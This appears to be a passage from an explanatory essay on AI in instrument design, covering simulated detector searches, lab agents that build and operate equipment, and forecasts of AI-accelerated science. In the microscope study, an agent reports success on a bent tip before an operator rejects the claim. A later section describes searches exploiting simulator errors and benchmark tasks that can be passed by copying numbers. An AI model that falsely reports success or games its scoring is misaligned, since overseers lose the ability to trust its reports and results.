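Krenn and colleagues published their designs as the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo. They report more than 50 designs in the abstract and 50 in the main text, but the counts for the four targets add up to 59, including 39 for neutron-star mergers.

The researchers then simplified three of the designs by hand to find out how they worked. Most of the designs they examined have two arms in an L, as LIGO does, but laser light enters each arm from the side instead of through the beam splitter at the corner. The general-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one 152-watt laser. Keeping two lasers exactly in step might be too hard with current technology, so the researchers suggest splitting the light from one. The arrangement resembles an idea that the physicist Ronald Drever published forty years earlier.

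The supernova design is less familiar. Light from the arms passes through a small cavity between mirrors that weigh only 10 grams. The light pushes the mirrors, and their movement changes the light. In the simulation, this makes the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding little quantum noise. Physicists already knew the underlying effect, called an optical spring, but the researchers describe this use of it as a new generalisation.

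These gains exist only in simulation. The researchers say that most of the designs would fit LIGO's existing sites without extreme changes, but they leave detailed work on control, light losses and thermal noise for later. A finished design would save little time by itself, since LIGO spent most of its 43 years on prototypes, construction and commissioning.

### Smaller experiments and faster simulators

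Mario Krenn, who led the detector search with Yehonathan Drori, started with tabletop experiments. In 2016 he and his colleagues published an automated search for arrangements of optical parts that produce chosen quantum states of light. Armezzani, Jaouni and colleagues (2026) report in *ESQUERANTO* that experimenters have since built several computer-designed quantum-optics experiments, citing work from 2018 and 2024. The 2018 experiment produced *entanglement*, a quantum link between particles, among photons that each had more than two possible states. These experiments are better evidence that software can find a layout that works in practice than the detector designs are.

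*XLuminA* (Rodríguez, Arlt and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) applied the approach to microscopes. Its differentiable simulator made the search about 10,000 times faster than established methods, so a search that used to take a day would take about nine seconds. The software rediscovered three well-known microscopy experiments and found a new design that, in simulation, shows details finer than the usual limit set by the wavelength of light. The rediscoveries show that a search can find designs that work, but they are an easier test if people chose the available parts knowing what the answers required.

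Finesse, the simulator that LIGO physicists generally use, does not report slopes. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate it. Such a network, called a *surrogate*, is fast and differentiable but only approximate. They trained it on a million random designs, used it to search for better ones, checked those with Finesse and trained it again on the results. The table shows how long each method took to reach the same sensitivity, including the time spent simulating random designs.

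| Settings in the design | Finesse alone | With the surrogate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 h 10 min | 54 min | 1.3 times |
| 85 | 6 h 5 min | 1 h 50 min | 3.3 |
| 169 | 32 h 15 min | 3 h 24 min | 9.5 |

The advantage grows with the size of the design because Finesse needs more runs to find each slope. Some of the advantage comes from hardware, since the surrogate used graphics processors and Finesse could not. The researchers fixed the size of the grid, the direction of the beam splitters and the position of the light detector, so this was mainly a test of speed.

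Another solution is to write a simulator that is differentiable from the start. Armezzani and colleagues describe Differometer, a 2026 program that does this for gravitational-wave detectors using the same kind of physical description as Finesse. It is a tool for tuning large designs quickly, not a new detector. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) presents IfoScout, which combines differentiable simulation with *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error. Reinforcement learning can handle choices that don't vary smoothly, such as which material to use.

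esQueranto, released in October 2026, simulates individual photons as well as the way a beam spreads and focuses. One circuit that a search with it has found takes in ten photons. When two detectors register one photon each, the other eight are in an entangled state that could make some measurements more precise. The optimiser tries to make this score as small as possible:

score = (1 − *F*) + *w* × (1 − *p*)

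*F* measures how closely the result matches the wanted state, with 1 being perfect, *p* is the chance of success, and people choose the weight *w*. Suppose one circuit succeeds only 10% of the time but makes the right state whenever it does, while another succeeds 70% of the time but has an *F* of only 0.5. The software picks the circuit with the lower score. With *w* = 1 they score 0.9 and 0.8, so it picks the second, which makes the wrong state. With *w* = 0.1 they score 0.09 and 0.53, so it picks the first.

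In simulation, the new circuit succeeds about six times as often as the best human-designed scheme. An example search for this kind of circuit took 18.8 seconds on one graphics processor. The simulation starts with exactly three photons in each of three inputs and one in the fourth, a state that is hard to prepare in a laboratory.

### Designing a particle detector all at once

Physicists usually design a particle-physics experiment in sequence, choosing the shape of the detector, then the rules for which collisions to record, then the analysis. *End-to-end optimisation* adjusts all of these together to improve the final measurement. The resulting design might use a coarser sensor, for example, if better analysis can make up for it. *Toward the End-to-End Optimization of Particle Physics Instruments with Differentiable Programming* (2022) set out the programme and discussed possible uses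 in gravitational-wave detectors too. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, still describe it as at an early stage. Part of the difficulty is that the number of layers in a detector can't change smoothly, and neither can the decision about which signals belong to the same particle.

Researchers have made more progress on individual parts of detectors. According to *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues, 2026), machine learning was first used to design a particle-physics instrument in 2017, when it helped optimise a shield against unwanted particles for SHiP, an experiment planned at CERN. In 2024 some of the same researchers used reinforcement learning to decide how many sensor layers a detector should have and where to put them.

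Zoccheddu and colleagues then gave the same two design problems to four general language models with no special training for the task. The models were given the rules and the best designs so far, and proposed up to 350 new ones. One problem was a calorimeter, which measures a particle's energy by stopping it. For hadrons, the family of particles that includes protons, evenly spaced layers gave an energy error of 25.2% at the higher of two test energies. The best language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reduced this to 20.1%, while reinforcement learning reached 18.1%. Adjusting Gemini's layer positions with a conventional optimiser also brought the error down to 18.1%. For electrons and photons, though, three of the four models did slightly worse than even spacing.

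The researchers conclude that a language model is useful for finding a promising arrangement, and that a dedicated optimiser is useful for refining it. This conclusion fits their results, but the simulated detectors were deliberately simple and the models are now more than a year old.

### Language models that run the simulator themselves

Later systems let a language model build simulations and learn from the results. *GRACE* (2026) describes one that designs particle-physics experiments. It builds a simulation of an experiment from a written request or a published paper, then tries out changes. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) says that GRACE's suggestions are in line with upgrades physicists already consider important. This is a good sign, though the language model may have read about those upgrades in training. GRACE uses simplified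 detectors, and human experts still have to check its proposals.

In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) asked language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to improve the program that searches for detector designs instead of proposing detectors themselves. The models developed a way to choose the starting design by elimination. The program scores 64 earlier gravitational-wave designs, keeps the best eight, improves each for three minutes, keeps the best two and finally continues with one. The models also changed a standard optimiser so that it takes smaller steps as time runs out.

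The researchers tested the result on eight detector layouts not used in its development. It scored 0.204 on average, compared with 0.452 for the best standard optimiser given the same time (lower is better). We can't convert that difference directly into a number of extra detections. On one layout, a simpler version of the system did better than the full one, scoring 0.371 against 0.408.

*NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) set a harder test. It gave seven language models the specifications of published neutron instruments, which guide a beam of neutrons onto a sample to study its structure. The specifications listed the parts in order, so the models had to rebuild each instrument in a simulator rather than invent it. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, rebuilding 7 of 16 instruments when it wrote the whole design at once and 5 when it could use simulation tools. With only 16 tasks and one attempt at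 each, its true success rate when writing the whole design at once could be anywhere from 23% to 67%.

In one of the 16 tasks, the models had to improve an instrument. An ordinary optimiser had made it 2.95 times as good as the starting design, and the target was 80% of the way to that result. None of the seven models tested reached the target, but they did not include the strongest models available at the time.

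Leading models did much better at another task, tuning a fixed layout. They had to set a few numbers so that the beam's width and spread came within 5% of a hidden design's, and they succeeded 98 to 99% of the time. None of the scored tasks required a new layout, so we can't tell from these results whether a language model could invent one.

### How new is any of this?

| Work | Most it changed | Evidence |
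|---|---|---|
| Quantum-optics searches since 2016 | New layout | Several built |
| Krenn and colleagues, gravitational waves | New layout | Simulation only |
| XLuminA's new microscope | New layout | Simulation only |
| Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues, surrogates | Mostly tuning, on a grid that can hide unused parts | Simulation only |
| esQueranto's ten-photon circuit | New layout | Simulation only |
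| Zoccheddu and colleagues, particle detectors | New arrangement of sensor layers | Simulation only |
| Feng and colleagues, search programs | Tuning | Simulation only |
| Ding and Do, neutron instruments | Rebuilding and tuning | Simulation only |

None of this work has produced a new principle of measurement. The supernova detector comes closest, because it uses light pressure in an unfamiliar way, but the effect was already in the simulator. A search can't use physics that its simulator leaves out, so a program that models only lenses could never design a scanning tunnelling microscope.

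Armezzani and colleagues hope to widen the choice by putting light, moving mirrors, atoms and beams of matter into one simulator. A search could then combine effects that physicists usually model separately, and one combination might be a new principle. Somebody would still have to understand each effect well enough to program it. A language model could suggest an effect that no simulator includes, but researchers would have no quick way to score the idea and might have to do an experiment.

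### When a search exploits a mistake

An optimiser searches for designs with good scores, and an error in the simulator can produce a good score as easily as a good design can. The more designs the optimiser tries, the more likely it is to find such an error.

Krenn and colleagues ran into this problem when they calculated sensitivity at too few frequencies. The search produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at those frequencies, which made poor detectors look excellent. They switched to 100 frequencies, but for neutron-star mergers these are about 22 Hz apart on average, so a narrow enough peak could still inflate a design's score. A simple check is to score the finished design again at frequencies the search never used.

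The task itself can also be flawed. Ding and Do found nine ways to earn a good score without designing anything. In one case, training raised a small model's success rate from 18.0% to 98.7%, but they then found that copying two numbers from the instructions worked 96.3% of the time. They now try fixed answers and simple copying rules on every type of task before using it for training. Where the goal is a brighter beam, they also reject any design whose beam is more than 10% brighter than physics allows.

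Repeating the simulation catches some lucky results. Ding and Do simulated 230 designs that had passed three more times each, using different random numbers. About 80% passed every time and 5% failed every time. Most of the failures were close to the limit, so those designs were probably fragile rather than completely wrong.

A design also has to work despite small manufacturing errors. Krenn and colleagues changed the parts of their three simplified detectors by up to 1%, one at a time, and then readjusted the lasers. This compensated for the changes to most parts, but a few parts would have to be made very accurately.

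Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues checked a surrogate's designs with the simulator Finesse, which catches the surrogate's mistakes but not those in Finesse itself. Grosso and colleagues describe a similar danger in data analysis, where software that has learned the quirks of simulated data can pass every test on such data and then fail on real measurements. Two independently written simulators are less likely to share a programming error, but both may leave out the same physical effect.

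For that reason, the most useful next test of the supernova detector would probably be to build the small cavity, with its 10-gram mirrors, in a laboratory. Physicists could then measure whether it amplifies a signal as predicted, without first building arms 4 km long.

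## Can AI build, calibrate and run a new instrument?

To test the supernova detector's small cavity, someone would have to make or buy its parts, line them up and work out what the readings mean. By late 2026, AI systems had done versions of all these jobs. They had built a circuit board and a tabletop laser, and prepared a scanning tunnelling microscope for use. But these were all well-known types of device, people had set up the equipment beforehand, and the results come from very few trials.

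### Running fixed equipment is not making new equipment

In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) surveys the field, which King's group helped start with Adam, a robot that chose and ran growth experiments on yeast.

In such laboratories, people have already decided what the machines can do and measure. The software picks from those options, for example by setting a temperature or mixing chemicals in new proportions. A laboratory that runs a thousand experiments a week is therefore good evidence that software can search quickly through an instrument's settings, but no evidence that it can make an instrument.

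King writes that today's systems generally recombine procedures from their documentation or training data. In his view, an open-ended AI scientist must eventually be able to design and commission new instruments. He thinks progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries is ahead of schedule, so his account of what is missing carries some weight.

Even switching a self-driving laboratory to a different experiment takes a lot of manual engineering, according to *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a system that works out the laboratory's layout, the robots' skills and the sequence of steps from a scientific goal. This could save engineers much of the work, but it helps a laboratory use instruments rather than make them.

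### Making the parts

Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS*, describe an agent that designed, built and tested a circuit board. A person asked for a filter to remove the 60 Hz hum of mains electricity from a sensor's signal. The agent decided how strong the filter had to be and designed the board. After the person approved its plan, it ran a robot arm, a circuit printer and a machine that places components. It finished in 2 hours 39 minutes with no further help.

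The agent had set a target of at least 40 decibels (dB). For a voltage that falls from *V*₁ to *V*₂, the reduction in decibels is

20 × log₁₀(*V*₁ / *V*₂)

A 40 dB reduction therefore leaves 1% of the hum. The finished board achieved 50.6 dB, which leaves about 0.3%.

Before using any material, the agent scanned the bench, built a simulation from the scan and rehearsed the job in it. The rehearsal exposed five defects, including a test plan that would have rejected a good board.

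This is impressive, but a single success doesn't show that the system is reliable, since one that fails half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first run. The filter was also a standard circuit that the existing machines could make. Cryo-EM had to wait for a new kind of detector, which no circuit printer could have made.

Machining results are less complete. *MillBill* (2026) compares agents that plan how to cut a part from a solid block, and scores them on simulated workpieces. On one part, an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.8% and one built on GPT-6 Astra scored 1.1%. On another, Astra scored 100% and Opus 48.2%. MillBill, a specialised agent, scored above 90% on both, but only 64.5% on one of its worst parts. A part with a high score may still be unusable, as when a lens holder is 94% correct but the error is in the hole for the lens. In a real workshop, somebody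 also has to turn the block and clamp it again between cuts, and most of these parts needed at least four such setups.

Agents have also run established manufacturing processes. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) connects an agent to a machine for atomic layer deposition, a chipmaking technique that builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. The language model writes a structured request, and ordinary software turns it into a command. *AgentAM* (2026), on metal 3D printing, cites interviews with more than 30 companies, which cared more about reliability and checking than about the model's capability. It calls for safeguards that work even when the language model misbehaves.

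### Putting optical parts in line

Optical instruments are a hard test for a robot because small errors matter. In *AI-Driven Robotics for Free-Space Optics*, Uddin, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on four standard optical layouts. In response to one request, the model laid out a small Michelson interferometer, the design LIGO is based on, with two mirrors, a beam splitter and a camera. A robot arm then placed the parts to within about 0.5 mm and 0.2°.

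That is not accurate enough, because a mirror tilted by 0.2° turns the reflected beam by 0.4°, which puts it 7 mm off target after one metre. The robot therefore picked up a second tool, which has motorised keys to turn the fine-adjustment knobs on the mirrors, and used a camera to bring the two beams together.

In a follow-up, Choi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Closed-Loop Robotic Assembly, Alignment and Self-Recovery*, had a robot build a laser from ten components scattered on a table. To centre a lens, the robot makes a small trial move Δ*x* and measures how far the spot of light shifts, Δ*y*. If the spot was originally a distance *y* from its target, the next move should be

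−Δ*x* × (*y* + Δ*y*) / Δ*y*

Suppose the spot is 2 mm off target and a trial move of the lens by 0.5 mm brings the spot 0.4 mm closer. The spot is now 1.6 mm off, so the robot should move the lens another 0.5 × 1.6 / 0.4 = 2 mm in the same direction. The robot then measures again and repeats the correction until the spot is close enough.

The laser worked. When the researchers then moved its lens by about a centimetre, the robot restored the beam in all ten trials, taking 2.8 minutes on average. When they turned the mirror knobs at random, it restored the beam in nine of ten. With so few trials, the true success rate in the second test could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. The researchers show videos of two successful builds but give no success rate for building the whole laser.

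People had mounted every component in a printed housing with a magnetic base and a marker for the cameras, and a person supplied the layout. The robot can correct a misaligned mirror by turning knobs, but that won't fix a dirty mirror or an unworkable layout. Choi and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they say that their method removes the last hurdle to automating optics laboratories on a large scale.

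### Running microscopes and X-ray beamlines

Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, used language models to operate an atomic force microscope. One agent controls the microscope by running code the model has just written, and another analyses the data. This approach is flexible, but a mistake in the code can reach the hardware directly. King considers it unsafe to turn a model's text into robot commands without first checking them against the equipment's limits and safety rules.

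Other groups are trying agents at synchrotron beamlines, the stations where researchers aim X-rays at a sample. In *Lightfall*, Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues (2026) describe control software with a built-in agent that can do anything from moving one motor to running a whole scan. They were testing it at the Advanced Light Source in California. *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (2025) describes tests of agents at an X-ray beamline and a robotic materials station, but says fully autonomous use in real laboratories "remains elusive".

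Some recorded errors are errors of judgement. *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025) reports that software agents choosing where to measure a wafer took too many readings near its edge and left other regions almost unexplored. The agents, which used statistical models rather than language models, gave too much weight to places that already looked interesting and too little to unexplored ones.

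*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) tested ten agent configurations in 1,850 runs and found a gap in scientific reasoning. The title of *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) gives another reason for caution. An agent that passes a benchmark may be fit for the tasks in it but fail at tasks it has not seen, and most tasks on a new instrument are ones it has not seen.

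A new instrument also needs its own control software, and language models can already help write it. *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026) shows how researchers can use a model to help develop control programs for hardware that can serve as either a single-pixel camera or a microscope that maps electric currents produced by light. The researchers still have to assemble the hardware.

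### Working out what the readings mean

King describes a measurement with this formula:

*z* = *g*(*q*, *s*, *e*) + ε

Here *z* is the instrument's reading, *q* is the quantity we want to know, *s* is the state of the instrument, *e* is the environment and ε is error. Calibrating the instrument means finding the rule *g*. The makers of an established instrument have already found it, but nobody yet knows the rule for a new one, and *s* may include faults nobody has thought of.

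AI agents already have trouble with hidden faults on a familiar instrument. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, asked language models to prepare the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. To do this, an operator pulses the voltage or presses the tip lightly against the surface until the images are sharp, which can take hours. No one can see the atoms at the end of the tip, and the same action can help or harm. In one run, a 5-volt pulse spoiled the tip and a second, identical pulse sharpened it.

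A human expert first taught the agent, which kept notes on what it had learned. The expert also judged the final images.

| Situation | Outcome | Human help during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Tip deliberately damaged (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Success in 71 minutes | None |
| Another tip and a jammed motor, with the jam mentioned in the instructions (Claude Opus 5) | Success in 116 minutes | None |
| Same jam and same instructions (GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model) | Failure | One message to resume |
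| Tip secretly bent | Failure | An expert took over and also failed |
| No clean area of the sample within reach | Failure after 222 minutes, then success in 29 | An operator turned the sample holder by hand |
| Motor jam not mentioned | Eventual success | An operator revealed the jam and raised the motor's voltage |

The two successes without help are good evidence that an agent can do a skilled job on a real instrument when it faces a kind of fault it knows about. The failures mostly involved something it had not been taught. When the tip was bent, the agent first reported success, and the operator had to reject the claim. The agent later noticed that something was wrong but never identified the bend. The expert did no better at getting a sharp image, although the bend was plainly visible in a photograph taken through an ordinary microscope.

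When the motor jammed without warning, the agent guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and onto glue, so it ordered longer moves. Even after the operator had raised the voltage, 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nm. The agent recognised that it could not use the number of steps it had ordered to work out how far the tip had moved, but it did not find the cause, whereas Binnig and Rohrer traced a similar error to their ceramics.

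Cheng and colleagues also cite mixed results from other laboratories. An agent at an X-ray instrument found and corrected an unexpected motor offset. Another, working with a diamond quantum sensor, missed how a small leftover calibration error affected its next experiment.

### Can a language model teach bench skills?

If robots are not ready, AI might still help by advising the people who do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants were randomly assigned to use the internet with or without language models, and spent up to eight weeks on biology tasks without human guidance.

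Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine successes, the results are compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Language models showed signs of helping on individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

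The trial provides little evidence about later models, because it ran from June to August 2025 and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the end. It provides even less about skilled instrument builders, who are better placed to recognise a wrong answer and ask a useful follow-up question. The participants also worked in a laboratory that was already equipped, so nobody had to build or commission anything.

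### How quickly could this improve?

Some of the improvement may come from better models running on the same hardware. After receiving the same warning about the jammed motor, Claude Opus 5 switched to smaller moves and checked each one, while GPT-5.4 mini kept commanding larger ones. Each model had only one run, but the difference suggests that some failures will disappear as models improve.

Experts may also be able to help more people without travelling. The TEA laser's inventors could have given some of their advice by watching an agent's camera and typing a message. In the microscope experiments, the jam needed only a warning and a change of voltage, but someone had to be in the room to turn the sample holder, because it had no motor.

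Agents could also keep much better records than people do. Zhou and colleagues' agent records a prediction before each action and the result afterwards. Cheng and colleagues' software stores every command with the readings that followed. Such logs would include the failed attempts that published articles leave out, and future models could learn from these logs. The logs would be most useful if many laboratories used the same equipment.

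Rare faults are the main reason to expect slower progress. Suppose an instrument can fail in a hundred ways, and each fault appears independently in one run out of 200. About 39% of runs will have at least one fault. Yet after 50 runs, there is a 78% chance that any particular fault has never appeared. An agent would meet faults often, and many would be new to it. The problem is worse for the first instrument of its kind, because there are no logs from earlier copies to learn from.

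Practising on real equipment is slow too, because nobody can reset it or copy it thousands of times, as they can with software. Simulated practice helps only with the faults its programmers included. King adds that even in automated laboratories, technicians open packages, load samples and clear faults. He thinks *cloud laboratories*, which run experiments for remote customers, are poorly suited to custom-built apparatus and to work that depends on an expert's hands-on skill.

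AI will probably speed up the making of small instruments from standard parts first. Choi and colleagues' robot can try again within minutes if it misplaces a lens. An agent commissioning a detector like LIGO would have only a couple of machines to learn on, and a mistake could disable one of them.

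## Would slow instruments hold back a century of progress in a decade?

People who expect AI to compress a century of progress into a decade are thinking of much more capable systems than those that have so far aligned lasers and sharpened microscope tips. According to the two best-known forecasts, slow experiments and hardware would hold back progress but not prevent a tenfold speed-up.

### What the forecasts say

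In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) predicts that AI will let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei has worked in biology and now runs the AI company Anthropic, so he knows laboratory work but also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The 5 to 10 years start only once there are millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This AI would have no body, but it could direct people and control laboratory machines.

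His argument depends on instruments. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a broad tool such as a new microscope or the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because a few skilled people make many of them, often on small budgets, and many could have been made years earlier.

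CRISPR, his main example of a late discovery, is weaker evidence than it looks. He says that biologists had known of it in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. But in the 1980s they had found only an unexplained pattern of repeated DNA. They did not show that it belonged to an immune system until 2007, and gene editing followed within about six years. Much of the delay came before anyone knew what CRISPR did, and finding that out required experiments and many sequenced genomes.

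Amodei limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup because of physical delays. Cells grow at their own pace, and researchers have to repeat experiments and hardware designs an "irreducible" number of times. He is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, partly because new microscopes and expensive laboratories would have to work on the first try. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, since a lot of work might run in parallel.

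In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI will probably match the research effort of all human scientists within two decades, and that a century of technological progress in the following decade is more likely than not. In their model, each advance makes the next one harder to find, and people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so research effort has to grow about 600-fold over the decade. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply it by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which brings the requirement to 10,000-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or nearly ten-million-fold in ten years, about a thousand times more than required.

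The allowance for experiments is the weakest part of this calculation, because it assumes that extra thinking can make up for waiting. If a detector takes three years to build, a thousand times as much analysis won't shorten the wait unless somebody finds a way to build the detector faster or do without it.

Even if AI makes part of a line of research instant, the whole can go ten times faster only if that part took at least 90% of the time. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests that pure mathematics might qualify, because perhaps 90% of the bottleneck is thinking and a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds. NASA's space instruments fall far short of that threshold, since on average more than half of their development time comes after the critical design review.

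MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. If half of all fields continued at today's pace, the other half would need to go 19 times faster for the average to reach ten times today's pace. That might be possible in mathematics and computer science, but a century of new theorems would do little for someone waiting for an Alzheimer's treatment. Fast fields also depend on slow ones for data. AlphaFold, the program that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, was trained on structures that people had spent decades measuring.

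### The serial objection

Sometimes researchers need one instrument to find out what the next one must do. For example, researchers developed electrophoresis because the ultracentrifuge was poor at separating proteins. A second team working alongside the ultracentrifuge's inventor would not have known that it needed electrophoresis.

Call the time from an instrument's first design to its first discovery a *generation*. If a field needs *g* generations in a row and each takes *d* years, the total time is

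*T* = *g* × *d*

Suppose that a century of progress contains four generations of instruments, each dependent on the one before and each taking 25 years. To fit them into a decade, each generation could take only 2.5 years. If each took five years, the four would take twenty years, which is still five times as fast as before.

Every generation also has to stay on schedule. If each has an 80% chance of finishing within 2.5 years, the chance that all four do is only 41% (0.8⁴).

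| Instrument | From idea to first discovery | Speed-up needed to take 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| PCR | About 2 years, 1983 to 1985 | None |
| Scanning tunnelling microscope | About 4 years, 1978 to 1982 | 1.6 times |
| Nanopore sequencing | At least 25 years, from 1989 | 10 |
| LIGO | 43 years, 1972 to 2015 | 17 |

Nobody knows how many generations of instruments, each depending on the one before, a century of progress contains. If there were ten, each would have to take a year to fit into a decade, which is less time than PCR took. The objection would be much weaker if there were only two, since each could take five years.

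### Can more thinking shorten the chain?

Amodei replies that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries don't depend on one another. If so, forty teams could develop forty instruments in the time one takes. Parallel work also helps when nobody knows which approach will succeed. If each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a working instrument in five years, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one. Running attempts in parallel could have helped in the search for nanopore proteins. It reduces the number of failed rounds, but the successful attempt still takes five years.

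Adding workers also gets harder as their number grows. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a shortage of researchers and other inputs has usually held technology back more than difficulty coordinating them. If automation makes those inputs grow extremely quickly, finding ways to use them all at once may become the bigger problem.

A team can sometimes start the next generation of instruments before the current one has finished its work. Suppose an experiment will show which of five possible targets to study next. AI could design an instrument for each, and the team could order the parts that all five share before the result is in. LIGO's team did something similar when it installed early parts of the upgrade while the first detectors were still searching. This doesn't work if the next target is one nobody has thought of.

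A better design might make one generation of instruments unnecessary. At five years per generation, building three instead of four would cut the total from 20 years to 15. How often this is possible depends on what the skipped instrument was for. A good simulation might do some of the work of an instrument meant to test mirrors and controls, but it can't replace one meant to find an unknown kind of signal.

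MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to get more from existing equipment by reanalysing old data and choosing experiments carefully. They think planning the most useful experiments would be worth the equivalent of millions of years of human work. Discoveries like the first fast radio burst, which lay in an archive for six years, need no new hardware, so they could come early in the decade. But once AI has searched the archives thoroughly, further discoveries will depend on new measurements.

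Faster funding and approval would help some projects a lot, as they would have helped Russell Young's scanning microscope. But LIGO spent only about an eighth of its 43 years waiting for decisions. AI could write a proposal overnight, but funders would still have to choose among proposals, and might receive many more of them.

Amodei's discussion of drug trials suggests one way approvals could speed up without reform. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to measure the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. An instrument with a strong, clear signal should also convince people faster, although it would still have to be built first.

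### What a robot-run industry would change

If robots made the parts, fabrication might become much faster. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how quickly an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He assumes AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, and says current systems are not close to this. A $30,000 robot that replaces workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of round-the-clock work.

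Binder uses US government tables from 2017 of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today, extra factories are of little use without extra workers. If factories could also make the workers, the economy could reinvest most of its output, and he calculates that physical production would double roughly every year, or in well under two years when construction time is included.

But these figures measure how much an economy makes, not how long it takes to make one new thing. A second oven lets a kitchen roast twice as many chickens, but none of them is ready any sooner. The tables also describe goods that industry already knew how to make in 2017, so they don't show how long it would take to develop a detector that nobody has made before. *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Forethought's interview with Binder, discusses why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure,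 which is almost the opposite of what LIGO needed.

Extra capacity would still shorten queues at workshops and let teams test prototypes in larger batches. Robots could also work nights and weekends, so a machining job that takes 12 weeks at 40 hours a week (480 hours) could take less than three weeks if the machines never stopped. These changes would do little to shorten NASA's 3.5-year thruster test.

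A commenter on Amodei's essay argues that human-like robots could speed up physical experiments at least tenfold. That seems possible for experiments slowed by manual work, such as aligning lenses or moving samples. It is much less likely for those limited by how fast cells grow.

Robots would also arrive too late to help much with the first generation of instruments. Binder expects total economic production to take several years to double, and electricity output about four. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people could run many more experiments in the meantime, perhaps with AI managing them. If the first of four generations still takes five years, the other three must average 20 months each to fit within the decade.

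### The case for slower change

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that powerful AI would transform the world this quickly. According to the Berkman Klein Center's 2025 announcement of a talk on their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, the effects of advanced AI will unfold slowly even if they are transformative. The paper distinguishes between AI methods, the products people build with them and the adoption of those products. In slides on the same work, Narayanan finds "speed limits at every stage", including safety, laws and the need to reorganise workplaces, and expects the transformation to take decades. He compares AI to electricity, which factories had to reorganise to use well.

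Slow adoption of a new instrument need not delay the first discovery made with it. But a century of progress would also include thousands of later discoveries by people who did not build the instruments they used, and slow adoption could delay those.

*AI is not normal technology* replies that slow early effects would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. This is a fair point about the long run, but it helps less with a forecast for a particular decade, because a slow start uses up part of the ten years.

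In a separate essay, *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor question whether more research output means more progress. They argue that the numbers of papers and researchers have grown exponentially while breakthroughs have not kept pace, and that AI could widen the gap by making papers easier to produce. A commenter on a repost of the essay objected that it deals with the language models of 2025, while the forecasts assume far more capable AI. The forecasts do assume that, but the essay still gives a good reason not to treat a rise in the number of papers as evidence that the forecasts are coming true.

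Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, thinks AI leaves the real bottlenecks in place, such as waiting for new equipment, queuing for shared machines and working with cells and mice. He compares AI with earlier information technology, whose economic benefits arrived more than a decade late because organisations had to change first. He expects a similar or worse delay in science. A delay that long would take up the whole decade covered by the forecasts, though AI might shorten it if it could do the reorganising itself.

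### Bench methods, laboratory machines and large facilities

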